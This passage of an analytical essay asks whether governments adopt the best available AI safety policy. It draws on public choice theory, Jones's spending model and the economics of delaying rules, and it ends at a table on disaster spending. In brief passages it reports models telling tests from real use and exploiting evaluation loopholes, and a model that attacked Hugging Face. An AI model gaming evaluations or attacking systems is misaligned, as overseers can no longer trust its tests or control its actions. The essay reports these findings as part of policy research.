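# Do Governments Choose the Best Available AI Safety Policy When Safety Slows Other Goals?

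## How to judge whether a safety policy is the best available

AI safety policy is what governments do to limit the harm that artificial intelligence causes. It includes laws that require developers to test their models or report accidents, public institutes that run their own tests, and controls on the sale of advanced chips. Much of it dates from after November 2023, when the British government held the first international summit on the subject at Bletchley Park, and much of it has since conflicted with the same governments' other goals. Testing requirements can delay a product, chip controls cost exporters revenue, and a strict state law may persuade a company to build its next data centre elsewhere. Colorado has repealed its AI Act before it took effect, and the European Union has postponed large parts of its own.

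A government improves its policy when it drops a badly written safety rule, since keeping the rule would not make anyone safer. Judging whether a particular retreat was a failure or common sense therefore requires a standard that does not depend on how dangerous one already thinks AI is.

### Terms

Expected net benefit is a policy's gains minus its losses, each weighted by its probability. The best available policy is the one with the highest expected net benefit among those a government could lawfully adopt and enforce, given what people knew at the time. The policy gap is the difference in expected net benefit between that policy and the one the government adopted. A competing goal is another government goal that a safety measure may slow, such as growth, investment, export revenue or a lead over a rival country.

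Judging whether a safety policy is the best available includes counting its effects on other goals. Lost growth is a harm, so a government that weakens a rule that would do more harm than good moves closer to the best policy. An overcautious regulator can therefore fall as far short of that policy as a lax one. Policies should be judged by what could be known when they were chosen, so a legislature that ignored a 20% chance of disaster chose badly even if the disaster never happened.

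A policy can count as available even if a majority would not pass it. If availability required majority support, almost every government would adopt the best available policy by definition, leaving no gap to explain between the best policy and the one adopted. Organised interests may help cause that gap by influencing the majority, so their influence can't also be part of the standard used to measure it.

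*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) argues that policy analysis cannot be value-neutral, because every method involves choices about what to measure and how to weigh it. The most an analyst can do is state those choices openly so that others can dispute them. The paper also describes regulatory failure, which occurs when a rule misses its stated aims or does net harm. The standard here is higher. A law that does a little good has not failed in that sense, but it leaves a policy gap if another law of the same cost would have done a lot.

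Governments can fall short in other ways too, and critics often run them together. Suppose that an all-powerful and perfectly informed world authority could write AI rules worth 100 units of net benefit. A real government has no power over foreign developers and employs only a few dozen qualified testers, so the best it can do is worth 60. Its legislature passes a weaker law worth 40 if the agency in charge enforces it fully. The agency doesn't, and the public gets 25. The ideal exceeds the available by 40, the available exceeds the adopted by 20, and the adopted exceeds the enforced by 15. Only the 20 is the policy gap. A critic who compares 25 with 100 and blames the legislature for the whole 75 is charging it with the limits of its jurisdiction and the failings of its civil service. (The line between adoption and enforcement can blur. A legislature that passes a law while knowing that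 it has given the agency no money to enforce it has made a choice about enforcement as well, and that part of the loss belongs in the gap.)

### Jones's calculation

Nobody has measured the 100, the 60 or the 40 for AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asked how much it would be worth paying to make human extinction less likely, without examining the details of any particular rule.

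American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so a measure that prevents one expected death is worth adopting if it costs less than that. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person who faces it. This is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000, but the payment protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years, and the country can spread it over time. Over two decades it comes to $5,000 a year per person, or between 5% and 6% of GDP, which Jones rounds to 5%.

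Jones cites Covid-19 as evidence that a country might really pay such amounts. The disease carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and the United States lost about 4% of GDP while responding to it. The comparison is only suggestive. As Jones concedes, the pandemic was short and there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. But the response does show that a rich country will accept a large economic loss to avoid a risk of death well under 1%, at least when the deaths have already begun.

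Being willing to pay $100,000 to remove a risk doesn't help if money can't remove it. Jones therefore adds a term for effectiveness. If s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the best s satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk, V is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption (about 180 for an average American), and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a risk of 1% and a deliberately low η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. So spending almost 2% of GDP could be justified even if the spending is not very effective at reducing the risk.

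The full model's baseline assumes a 1% risk that strikes once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade. Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew the risk from between 0% and 2% and varied the other main assumptions. The optimum averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, where the risk was tiny or spending reduced it too little. These figures exclude any value placed on future generations. Counting one future generation the size of the present one roughly doubles the average.

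He told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year and that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

Jones calls a 1% risk conservative, and it is compared with the survey he cites, in which the median estimate of existential risk among more than 2,500 published AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. But these are opinions about an unprecedented event, so they cannot be checked against past cases. A sceptic might put the risk a hundred times lower, at 0.01%. The table repeats the calculation for smaller risks, assuming an American population of 340 million.

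| Risk of death from AI | Worth to each person | Per person per year, over 20 years | Share of GDP per year | All Americans, per year | Optimum in Jones's baseline model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | $5,000 | 5.9% | $1.7 trillion | 15.8% of GDP, for 10 years |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $500 | 0.6% | $170 billion | zero |
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $50 | 0.06% | $17 billion | zero |

Public budgets for AI safety are far smaller than any of the dollar amounts. The main American office for testing advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, or about three cents per American. It received the same amount in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill before the House of Representatives would provide $20 million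 a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, believes the center needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet say exactly what the center would require.

In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the funding of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) at almost six times CAISI's, which implies a little under $60 million a year. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute. The Treasury didn't say over what period the money would be spent, but even if AISI spent it all in one year, it would come to less than £2 per Briton. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) noted that the same Budget contained £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. The trade association techUK, in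 *Budget Bytes* (2026), counted more than £415 million for AI security altogether, much of it for biosecurity and cyber defence.

Even at a risk of 0.01%, the amount Americans should be willing to pay each year is about 1,700 times CAISI's budget. The last column of the table shows why this doesn't establish a large policy gap. The $17 billion is the value of eliminating the whole risk, which no available policy would do. Once the model accounts for what the money achieves, the best amount to spend on a risk of 0.1% is zero, as Jones points out, and the same must hold at 0.01%. With his other baseline values unchanged, his formula gives zero for any risk below about 0.25%.

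That zero may also be wrong. It assumes that spending a full year's GDP removes half the removable risk, which implies that the first $310 billion removes well under 1% of it. Early spending may do far better, since the cheapest and most obvious precautions usually come first. CAISI at its present size would cost $200 million over two decades. If the risk is 0.01%, eliminating it is worth about $340 billion to Americans, so the centre would pay for itself by removing one part in 1,700 of the risk. It is unclear whether it does. According to Transformer, no company or federal agency has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, and its tests may not reduce the risk at all if nobody acts on the results.

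The two sides of the comparison also count different things. Jones's percentages cover everything a society gives up to reduce the risk, including what companies spend on their own safety work. The 4% of GDP in his Covid example was almost all lost economic activity rather than government spending. By the same accounting, if a safety rule slows a country's AI industry, the lost growth counts as spending on safety. A country with a tiny testing institute and strict laws could therefore be giving up a great deal for safety. Jones's calculation gives a reason to take AI risk seriously even at probabilities that many people would dismiss, but it can't show whether one law is better than another.

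### The case for waiting

Someone who accepts a high estimate of the danger can still reasonably think that a particular rule is premature.

Suppose a rule costs society 10 units a year and the government can drop it at no cost. There is a 20% chance that the harm it would prevent is real, and in a year everyone will know whether it is. Adopting the rule now costs 10 units in the first year, while waiting avoids that cost but leaves a 20% chance that the public suffers a year of harm. The two choices differ only in that first year, because afterward the government will have the rule if the harm is real and won't have it otherwise. Waiting is therefore better if a year of the harm would amount to less than 50 units, since 20% of 50 is 10.

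Carvão and colleagues warn that prescriptive rules for a young technology can lock early assumptions into law. Suppose, then, that this rule had to stay in force for five years whatever the evidence showed. Adopting it would cost 10 in the first year and, with a probability of 80%, another 40 over the next four years, when everybody would know the rule was useless. The expected waste from those later years is 32, which brings the total to 42, so waiting is now better for any first-year harm below 210. Economists call the 32 the option value of waiting, which is the value of keeping a choice open until the information arrives.

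Irreversible harm, by contrast, strengthens the case for adopting a rule now. If the government can drop the rule freely and the first year's harm would be 30, waiting looks right because 30 is below the threshold of 50. But if a year without the rule would cause a loss of 30 every year for ten years, whatever the government does later, waiting puts 300 at stake. With a one-in-five chance of harm, the expected loss is 60, compared with the 10 saved by waiting. If the harm is extinction, the government will never be able to use what it learns by waiting.

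Open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are a less dramatic example. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that nobody can recall such a model after its release and that its safeguards are easier to remove. A mistaken release is therefore permanent, while governments can usually reverse a mistaken law. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reached a related result in 2024. As Jones summarises it, delaying the adoption of a transformative technology can be best when its benefits and harms are both large and the harms are irreversible. The argument for waiting, which earlier favoured delaying the rule, here favours delaying the product.

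The example also assumed that the truth becomes known by itself after twelve months, which is its weakest assumption. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in a review that drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The dilemma is that AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. If a government acts early, it may entrench measures that don't work, but if it waits for conclusive data, it may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Carvão and colleagues trace a version of this idea to David Collingridge, who observed in 1980 that a technology is easy to steer before its effects are clear but hard to steer afterwards.

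The dilemma is more acute for some risks than for others. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence on the harms of AI-generated media and on cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For dangers that would come with future capabilities, the evidence still comes from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. As of their December 2025 cut-off, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. Obernolte called this a loss of control at the hearing FedScoop covered, though the scientists define the term more strictly than he does. Waiting had produced some new evidence, but only through an attack that harmed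 a company.

Waiting for more evidence may reveal less than governments hope. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold what they know, and most risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal duties. These problems have led to interest in rules that mainly produce information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers agree, recommends that policymakers set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. A duty to report costs less than most safety rules and is easier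 to repeal. It also makes the case for postponing expensive rules more credible, because a government that postpones a rule without collecting evidence takes the risk of waiting but doesn't gain the knowledge that would justify it.

### Three questions

People whose estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred will not agree on the best available policy, so for most AI laws nobody can calculate the gap. How a government reached its decision is easier to find out. Three questions bring out the parts that matter:

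1. What did the best assessment of the time recommend?
2. Did the reason for weakening the rule concern the risk, the rule's design or a competing goal?
3. Did new evidence prompt the change?

An assessment means a serious study by people with relevant expertise and no large stake in the result, such as an expert commission or an independent impact analysis. If the government did what the assessment recommended, its policy is probably close to the best available. If it did something else, that is a reason for suspicion but far from proof, since experts have blind spots and a legislature may know things about enforcement or public consent that the experts don't. For AI, a suitable assessment may not exist. Even the broadest scientific review of the risks, by Bengio and colleagues, deliberately makes no policy recommendations, so it can't settle which law a government should have passed.

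Suppose lawmakers shelve the rule that costs 10 a year, and three of them give different reasons. The first cites a study that lowered the estimated probability of harm from 20% to 5%. This is an argument about the risk, and at 5% waiting is right if the first-year harm would be below 200. The second objects that the rule makes firms file the same information twice. That is a design problem, which one would expect lawmakers to fix with a shorter form, so it doesn't fully explain why they dropped the whole rule. The third says that a company will build a data centre in the state once the rule is gone. The data centre may well be worth having, and shelving the rule could still be the best available decision, but only if lawmakers weighed the investment against the harm instead of letting the prospect of it end the discussion. Politicians also have a strong incentive to present a concern for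 investment as a concern about drafting, so their stated reasons need to be checked against what they changed.

The purpose of waiting was to gather new evidence. If a study, an incident or a failed trial prompted the policy change and supported its direction, the government was plausibly learning. If there was no new evidence, something other than knowledge must have changed, perhaps the officeholders or the strength of the lobbying. Even then, the change may have been right, because the original rule may have been a mistake from the start.

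The answers are most useful when considered together. A government that goes against the best assessment in favour of a competing goal, without new evidence, has probably chosen a policy worse than the best available, though how much worse is unknown. If the assessment and the evidence both favoured a retreat from a safety measure, even a large retreat can be sound policy. A regulator that keeps a restriction after the evidence has turned against it is being more cautious than the best available policy would be, even if its intentions are good.

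## Why the policy adopted may differ from the best one

A legislature can know which policy is best and still choose another. Public choice theory tries to explain such choices by assuming that voters, politicians, officials and firms respond to their own incentives in politics, as they do in markets. The economists who developed it wrote mostly about trucking, taxes and inflation, and they disagreed about how much waste politics produces. Their arguments still yield fairly definite predictions about who will lobby on AI, whether governments will drop safety rules or dilute them, and what happens as a deadline approaches.

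### Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

Suppose a safety rule is worth $3 to each of 100 million people and costs five AI companies $40 million each. The public gains $300 million and the companies lose $200 million, for a net gain of $100 million. American agencies value a statistical life at $10 million, so $3 is the value of cutting one person's risk of death by three in ten million. Across 100 million people, the rule would save about 30 lives, but nobody knows which people would be saved.

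Each company would pay up to $40 million to stop the rule. If a $10 million campaign had an even chance of success, one company could fund it alone and expect to come out $10 million ahead. An equally large campaign to save the rule would cost each citizen only ten cents, and the rule is worth $3 to each of them. But one person's ten cents would have almost no effect on whether the rule survives, and people who don't contribute would still benefit if it does. Hardly anyone will contribute, and for most people it isn't worth the time to find out that the rule exists.

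Mancur Olson explained this pattern in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People who share an interest do not automatically act together on it. Small groups do so more easily, because one member may gain enough to justify acting even without help from the others. A large group usually needs what Olson called selective incentives, private benefits that go only to contributors, such as the journals that professional associations send their members.

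Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, concludes that the weight of the interest groups on each side is a better guide to a political outcome than opinion polls. That weight depends on how many votes an industry and its suppliers can deliver, where those votes are, how much money the industry has and how much the public sympathises with it. Market power therefore converts only imperfectly into political power. For example, a very valuable company with a small workforce in one city may have plenty of money but deliver few votes.

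Lobbying on AI in Washington fits Olson's prediction. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. But large groups sometimes win, while Olson's argument, taken literally, implies that they almost never do. Even Tabarrok (2024), who fiercely opposes government control of AI in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, grants that American environmentalists won sweeping laws in the 1970s that served no existing interest of the government. Wealthy donors can also overcome a large group's difficulty in organizing by paying for advocacy themselves. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that philanthropists already have ample interest in funding AI governance.

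### Why dilution is likelier than defeat

Olson explained which groups organise, and George Stigler examined what they get from the state in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as a good that politicians supply in exchange for votes and money, and concluded that industries usually acquire it and benefit most from it. He tested this partly with the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where many farmers owned them, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. For AI, Stigler's theory predicts that costly safety rules will not be adopted unless they hurt the leading companies' competitors more than the leading companies themselves.

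In Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), a regulator wants support from both producers and consumers. Raising the price of a regulated product pleases producers and angers consumers, so the regulator sets it between the monopoly price, which producers want, and the competitive price, which consumers want. Near the monopoly price, a further increase adds almost nothing to profits but still angers consumers. Near the competitive price, a small increase adds a lot to profits and loses the regulator little support.

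The same reasoning applies to how strict a safety rule is. Let strictness be s, on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose the rule gives the public a benefit of 10s − s²/2 and costs companies s²/2, which means that the first steps help most and cost least. Net benefit is highest at a strictness of 5, where it equals 25. Now let the regulator give companies' losses w times the weight of the public's gains. The regulator's choice is then

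s = 10 / (1 + w)

With equal weights, strictness is 5. If companies count four times as much, strictness falls to 2 and net benefit to 16, which is almost two-thirds of what the public would get from the best rule. If they count nine times as much, strictness falls to 1 and net benefit to 9, so even a heavily biased regulator passes some rule.

In AI policy, this predicts that legislatures will raise thresholds, lengthen deadlines and delete audits more often than they will abandon a law. The prediction depends on the first steps costing companies little. The regulator who weights companies' losses fourfold would drop the law if every version forced them to spend 3 units on new compliance departments, even though the best version would still be worth 22. Repeal is therefore more likely when a law's burden is mostly fixed. Peltzman also expected regulators to favour producers in slumps and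 consumers in booms. This part of the theory fits AI badly, since governments have loosened their rules during an investment boom.

### Promises that a government won't keep

A government with no lobbyists to please could still fail to carry out the best policy. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build. The best policy is to announce that the state will never pay for flood defences there, so that people build elsewhere. But once there are houses on the plain, protecting them becomes worthwhile, and everyone can foresee that the government will do it. So people build there, and the state pays for dams that would have been unnecessary if they had built elsewhere.

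A deadline for AI companies creates the same problem. Suppose a law requires outside audits in two years. The audits are worth 50 to the public and cost companies 10 if they prepare in time, for a net benefit of 40. Companies that haven't prepared would have to suspend their products, at a cost of 80. If nobody is ready at the deadline, enforcing it would produce a net loss of 30, so a government that cares only about the public will postpone it. Companies can foresee this, and each knows that delaying is safer the more others delay, so few prepare and the public gets nothing instead of 40. A postponement then gives companies more reason to expect another.

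Elections can also discourage legislators from adopting worthwhile rules whose costs come before their benefits. Suppose a rule costs 10 a year from the start and prevents an accident that would cost 200 in the eighth year. The rule is worth adopting, but a legislator who faces voters in two years will have imposed costs of 20 by then with no benefit to show. Even in the eighth year, voters won't see the accident that the rule prevented. They could correct for this by rewarding foresight, but American voters have rewarded disaster relief much more than preparedness. Sometimes the bias favours caution. A drug regulator takes more blame for approving a harmful medicine than for delaying a useful one, and after a disaster legislators may fear blame for inaction.

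Callander adds that the industry gains political power while the government waits. As AI companies grow, they gain money, jobs and public standing that they can use to block rules, so a policymaker may learn what to do only once it is politically impossible. He points to the cryptocurrency industry, whose largest firms used their enormous market value to become the biggest political contributors of the 2024 American elections.

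This affects whether the government should wait. In the earlier example, waiting a year looked right for a rule that cost 10 a year and had a 20% chance of preventing a harm of 30 a year, but only because the government could still adopt the rule afterwards. Suppose instead that the industry would by then have an even chance of blocking it for four more years, while a rule already in force would survive. In each blocked year, the public would bear 30 in harm instead of the rule's cost of 10. The expected loss from waiting rises from 6 to 14, more than the 10 that waiting saves, so acting now is better. But an unnecessary rule might be just as hard to remove, which would restore some of the case for waiting.

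### Competition between jurisdictions

Governments also consider their neighbours' policies when they set their own. Suppose a company earns 100 a year in a large market and 5 in a small one, and a strict safety rule would cost it 20 a year in either. It will comply in the large market and threaten to leave the small one. A small state that wants the product may then weaken its rule, and others may follow to attract investment. Economists call this regulatory competition, or a "race to the bottom" when it makes rules laxer.

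The pressure toward stricter standards comes from the cost of making different versions. A company that has to build a safer model for a large market can sell that model everywhere or maintain a second, less restricted one. If the second version would cost more than it earns, the company sells only the safer model, and the strictest large market's rules become the standard everywhere. This is called the "Brussels Effect", after the EU. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the example of Apple, which adopted USB-C charging ports worldwide after the EU made them mandatory.

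Lancieri and his co-authors model AI regulation as a game. A government decides whether to regulate; companies then comply, evade the rules or withdraw; and the government decides how hard to pursue the evaders. When many governments are involved, companies can play them off against each other. In 2025, Lancieri and his co-authors judged that a Brussels Effect was unlikely for AI in the short to medium term, because Meta and Apple had already delayed or withheld AI products in Europe and because governments treat AI as a matter of national strategy. They expected "strategic fragmentation", in which countries insist on their own rules where it matters most to them and cooperate selectively elsewhere.

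The direction of the pressure should also depend on where a rule applies. A company that moves its data centre from California to Texas no longer has to follow California's rules on data centres, but it must still follow California's rules on models offered to Californians. Competition for investment should therefore weaken rules on building and training more than rules on products. A legislator who doesn't want to test a company's threat to leave may still weaken both kinds of rule.

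### What researchers know about capture in AI

Regulatory capture means that an industry has steered a regulator or a rule toward its own interests and away from the public's. People allege it far more often than they prove it. Daniel Carpenter argued in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a collection he edited with David Moss, that anyone claiming capture must give an account of the public interest that others can dispute, show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the change and did enough to plausibly cause a good part of it. The fact that companies like a rule doesn't meet any of these conditions by itself, because the rule may also be good policy.

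Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without the regulation, from weak capture, which only reduces its benefit. The biased regulator who chose a strictness of 2 in the example above would be weakly captured, because the public would still be worse off without the rule.

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts were Americans from Congress, universities and think tanks, and none worked for a company that builds general-purpose models. Experts described industry influence through agenda-setting in 15 interviews, through direct advocacy in 13, and over academic research in 10. Most interviewees worried that capture would produce weak rules or none, but most also thought that industry had not captured American AI policy at that point. They named 14 different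 goals for AI regulation, which shows how hard Carpenter's first condition is to meet. Interviews like these are good evidence of what insiders noticed in early 2024, but not of how much industry influence changed policy.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, often alongside claims that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape or harms the national interest. The count shows which tactics and arguments journalists report but, as Birhane and colleagues say, it can't show how much capture there is. An honest company with a good argument would also use several of the mechanisms, such as lobbying.

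In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested the idea of "information capture", in which companies gain control of a regulator by supplying more technical material than anyone else can answer. American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a rule, so Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and counted the sources each comment cited. Businesses formed the largest group but cited less than most others. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, trade associations and civil society groups contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments.

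Companies do not seem to overwhelm regulators with evidence in public comments, and they may have less need to. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the companies did, and firms can also lobby officials or testify before Congress. Comments may also matter less than their number suggests. Tran and colleagues cite research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules, which found that when agencies referred to comments, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Many of the 40 AI dockets have not led to a rule, so nobody can yet compare what commenters wanted with what they got.

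The information companies withhold may matter more than the information they submit. Callander summarises a 2024 working paper he wrote with H. Li, in which AI developers know more than the government about the possible harms of their products. The government has difficulty getting this information from them because they hope to profit from those products. The difficulty grows as the market becomes more competitive, which weakens the hope that rivals will expose each other's dangers. A government may therefore choose the wrong policy even if no one acts in bad faith, because the people who could correct it have the least to gain from doing so.

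### Bootleggers and Baptists

Industry can also gain from strict rules. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because legal shops would be closed. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the idea to AI, with safety advocates supplying the public justification and the largest developers getting a rule that hurts smaller competitors more. A $5 million audit equals 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 10% for a start-up with $50 million. The institute says that many of the advocates are sincere.

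AI companies face enough competition that they might well want protection from it. R Street reports that five or six companies have taken turns at the technological frontier, with another ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. Callander expects early entrants to act similarly by lobbying for technical standards that fit their own approach, which would push later entrants to copy it.

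Whether AI companies behave this way is less clear. Ball, a critic of central regulation, writes that technology firms have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for such barriers in recent decades. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also worried more about weak rules than excessive ones. Many frontier laws apply only above a threshold of computing power, which exempts most start-ups, although Ball warns that a fixed threshold will reach smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. Even if a large company supports a rule for selfish reasons, the rule may still be worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs its effect on competition.

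### Why political competition may limit the damage

The theories so far may make politics look worse than it is. Gary Becker, in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983), argued that wasteful policies are at a disadvantage because the losers lose more than the winners gain, which gives them more reason to fight. In the first example, stopping the rule saves companies $200 million and costs the public $300 million. If the government kept the rule, taxed each citizen $2.10 and used the money to pay companies' costs, each company would come out $2 million ahead and each citizen would still gain 90 cents. A politician who arranged this could win support from everyone. Becker accepted that citizens organise badly, but in his model their influence depended on how badly they organised compared with their opponents.

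Donald Wittman argued in *Why Democracies Produce Efficient Results* (1989) that voters needn't study every law themselves, because opposition candidates have reason to tell them how the government has harmed them, and they can follow the endorsements of groups they trust. Parties also outlive individual politicians and have reputations to protect, which discourages them from sacrificing long-term results to win one election. In his view, anyone who claims that democracy fails must be assuming that voters are extremely foolish, that political competition is weak or that bargains are very difficult to negotiate.

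This argument is a serious challenge, and it implies that a repeal may reveal costs that outsiders had overlooked. But AI safety meets the argument's conditions poorly. Voters can punish a party for a bad outcome only if they can see the outcome and connect it with a decision, and they can't see a small probability of disaster. Political competition also serves only the people who take part in it. If two-thirds of the $300 million benefit went to foreigners, the rule would still bring the world a net gain of $100 million, but the country adopting it would gain $100 million and lose $200 million. Even perfect competition for that country's votes would then lead it to reject the rule.

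### Government as the hazard

Tabarrok uses the same observation against safety advocates. Most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall outside any one country and after the next election, so governments have little reason to prevent it, but they have strong reasons to want military AI. He compares AI to nuclear technology, where governments restricted civilian power plants while building the most dangerous weapons in history. On this view, AI regulation would slow beneficial uses without restricting the state's own dangerous ones.

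A law that is good when passed may also come to work against its purpose. Tabarrok's example is the National Environmental Policy Act, a major victory for the environmental movement that now obstructs clean energy. He writes that solar and wind farms lack the exemptions from it that oil and gas have. The same could happen to a licensing system for AI models.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, replied in a comment on the post that supporters of regulation know it often doesn't work as intended, but think an unregulated race to build very powerful AI would end worse. He favoured targeted measures, starting with a requirement that companies tell the public what their internal systems can do. Another reader asked why anyone would entrust the distant future to firms that care about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that share and land prices reflect expected future income, so a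 retiring farmer doesn't exhaust soil he is about to sell. That argument applies to damage that would reduce the owner's wealth, but not to damage to strangers or to a disaster whose losses exceed everything the company owns. Tabarrok concedes that private incentives have large flaws.

Ball wants frontier developers to bear responsibility for major harms, but he thinks a single AI regulator would attract lobbying from every group that AI threatens. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could all press it to slow the technology down, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's work. Congress might also underfund the agency, as Ball notes it has done with the bureau that enforces chip export controls, even though both parties support those controls.

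Ball would have the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary and would protect companies from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The certifiers would compete on cost and method. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, shares Ball's fear of capture but wants no new system. He would rely on the ordinary law of negligence, contract and fraud, which courts can adapt case by case. The two proposals conflict because Ball would shield companies from some of the lawsuits on which Dickinson relies.

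Private regulators have incentives too. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), which inspired Ball's proposal, warns that regulators that sell their services to AI companies may help those companies cheat. Credit-rating agencies, which R Street names as a successful example of private governance, gave top grades before the 2008 financial crisis to many mortgage securities that later defaulted. The banks that issued those securities paid the agencies to rate them. Hadfield and Clark argue that a government could more easily supervise five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies, but it would still need money, expertise and the will to revoke a licence, all of which the critics of government expect it to lack.

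### Ways to bind a government

Governments that expect to be tempted to weaken a safety policy can try to make it harder to weaken. Callander suggests giving authority over AI to an independent agency, preferably before the industry is strong enough to choose its own regulator. Central banks are the usual model. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared rich countries since the 1950s and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no slower growth. Adam Posen objected that independence might not be the cause, because countries whose financial sector strongly opposes inflation tend to have both independent central banks and low inflation. Anyone can also check each month whether a central bank is meeting its target. An AI safety agency would have no comparable number, so it would be harder to tell whether the agency was independent, controlled by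 the industry or inactive.

Automatic deadlines have a mixed record, and they do little to bind a legislature that can move them with an ordinary vote. The American Clean Air Act of 1970 ordered carmakers to cut two of their main pollutants by 90% by the 1975 model year. The Environmental Protection Agency granted an extra year, and Congress then postponed the standards twice more. The interim limits still led carmakers to fit catalytic converters to most new cars from 1975. The results were worse in Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans. A 1997 law would have cut doctors' fees automatically whenever spending grew too fast. From 2003 Congress overrode the cuts 17 times, and in 2015 it abolished the formula.

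When the Pentagon shuts a military base it doesn't need, everyone gains a little, but one district loses many jobs. Congress let no major base close for about a decade before 1988, when it handed the choice to a commission. Under the procedure used from 1991, the president had to accept or reject the commission's list as a whole, and the closures went ahead unless Congress voted down the entire list within 45 days, which it never did. Five rounds between 1988 and 2005 closed more than 350 installations. The procedure succeeded because members could no longer save their own bases by trading votes, and because the closures happened if Congress did nothing. But each set of rounds needed a new law, and after 2005 Congress refused the Pentagon's requests for another round.

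A similar commission for AI could propose testing and audit requirements as one package, which would take effect unless the legislature rejected all of it. Companies would find it harder to remove the requirements one at a time. The package would also lock in the commission's mistakes, which matters more for a young technology than for an unneeded airfield. In the earlier example of waiting, a five-year commitment raised the expected cost of a rule from 10 to 42. A legislature could reduce that cost by allowing changes only after an independent body had published new evidence on the risk or on how the rule was working. The legislature could still repeal this condition, but would have to do so openly.

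## American disaster preparedness: a gap measured in dollars

Floods and storms recur, so economists can compare damage in places that prepared with damage in places that didn't. This makes American disaster policy one of the few fields where researchers have put a dollar value on part of a policy gap. Nobody can make the same comparison for an AI catastrophe, because none has happened. Disaster policy is also a fairly simple case. No large industry loses money when the government builds a levee, so if the government still prepares too little, lobbying against preparation is unlikely to be the reason.

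### Relief wins votes and preparedness doesn't

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched federal disaster spending with damage and votes in about 3,100 American counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending comes after a disaster, for instance to compensate farmers for lost crops or to clear debris, while preparedness spending comes beforehand and goes to things like flood control and hurricane planning.

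Between 1985 and 2004, disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion a year in property and crop damage. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, which was 6% of the combined spending. Relief spending also grew much faster than preparedness spending. The table shows spending per person in the three years before each election, in 2008 dollars.

| Election | Relief | Preparedness | Preparedness as a share of both |
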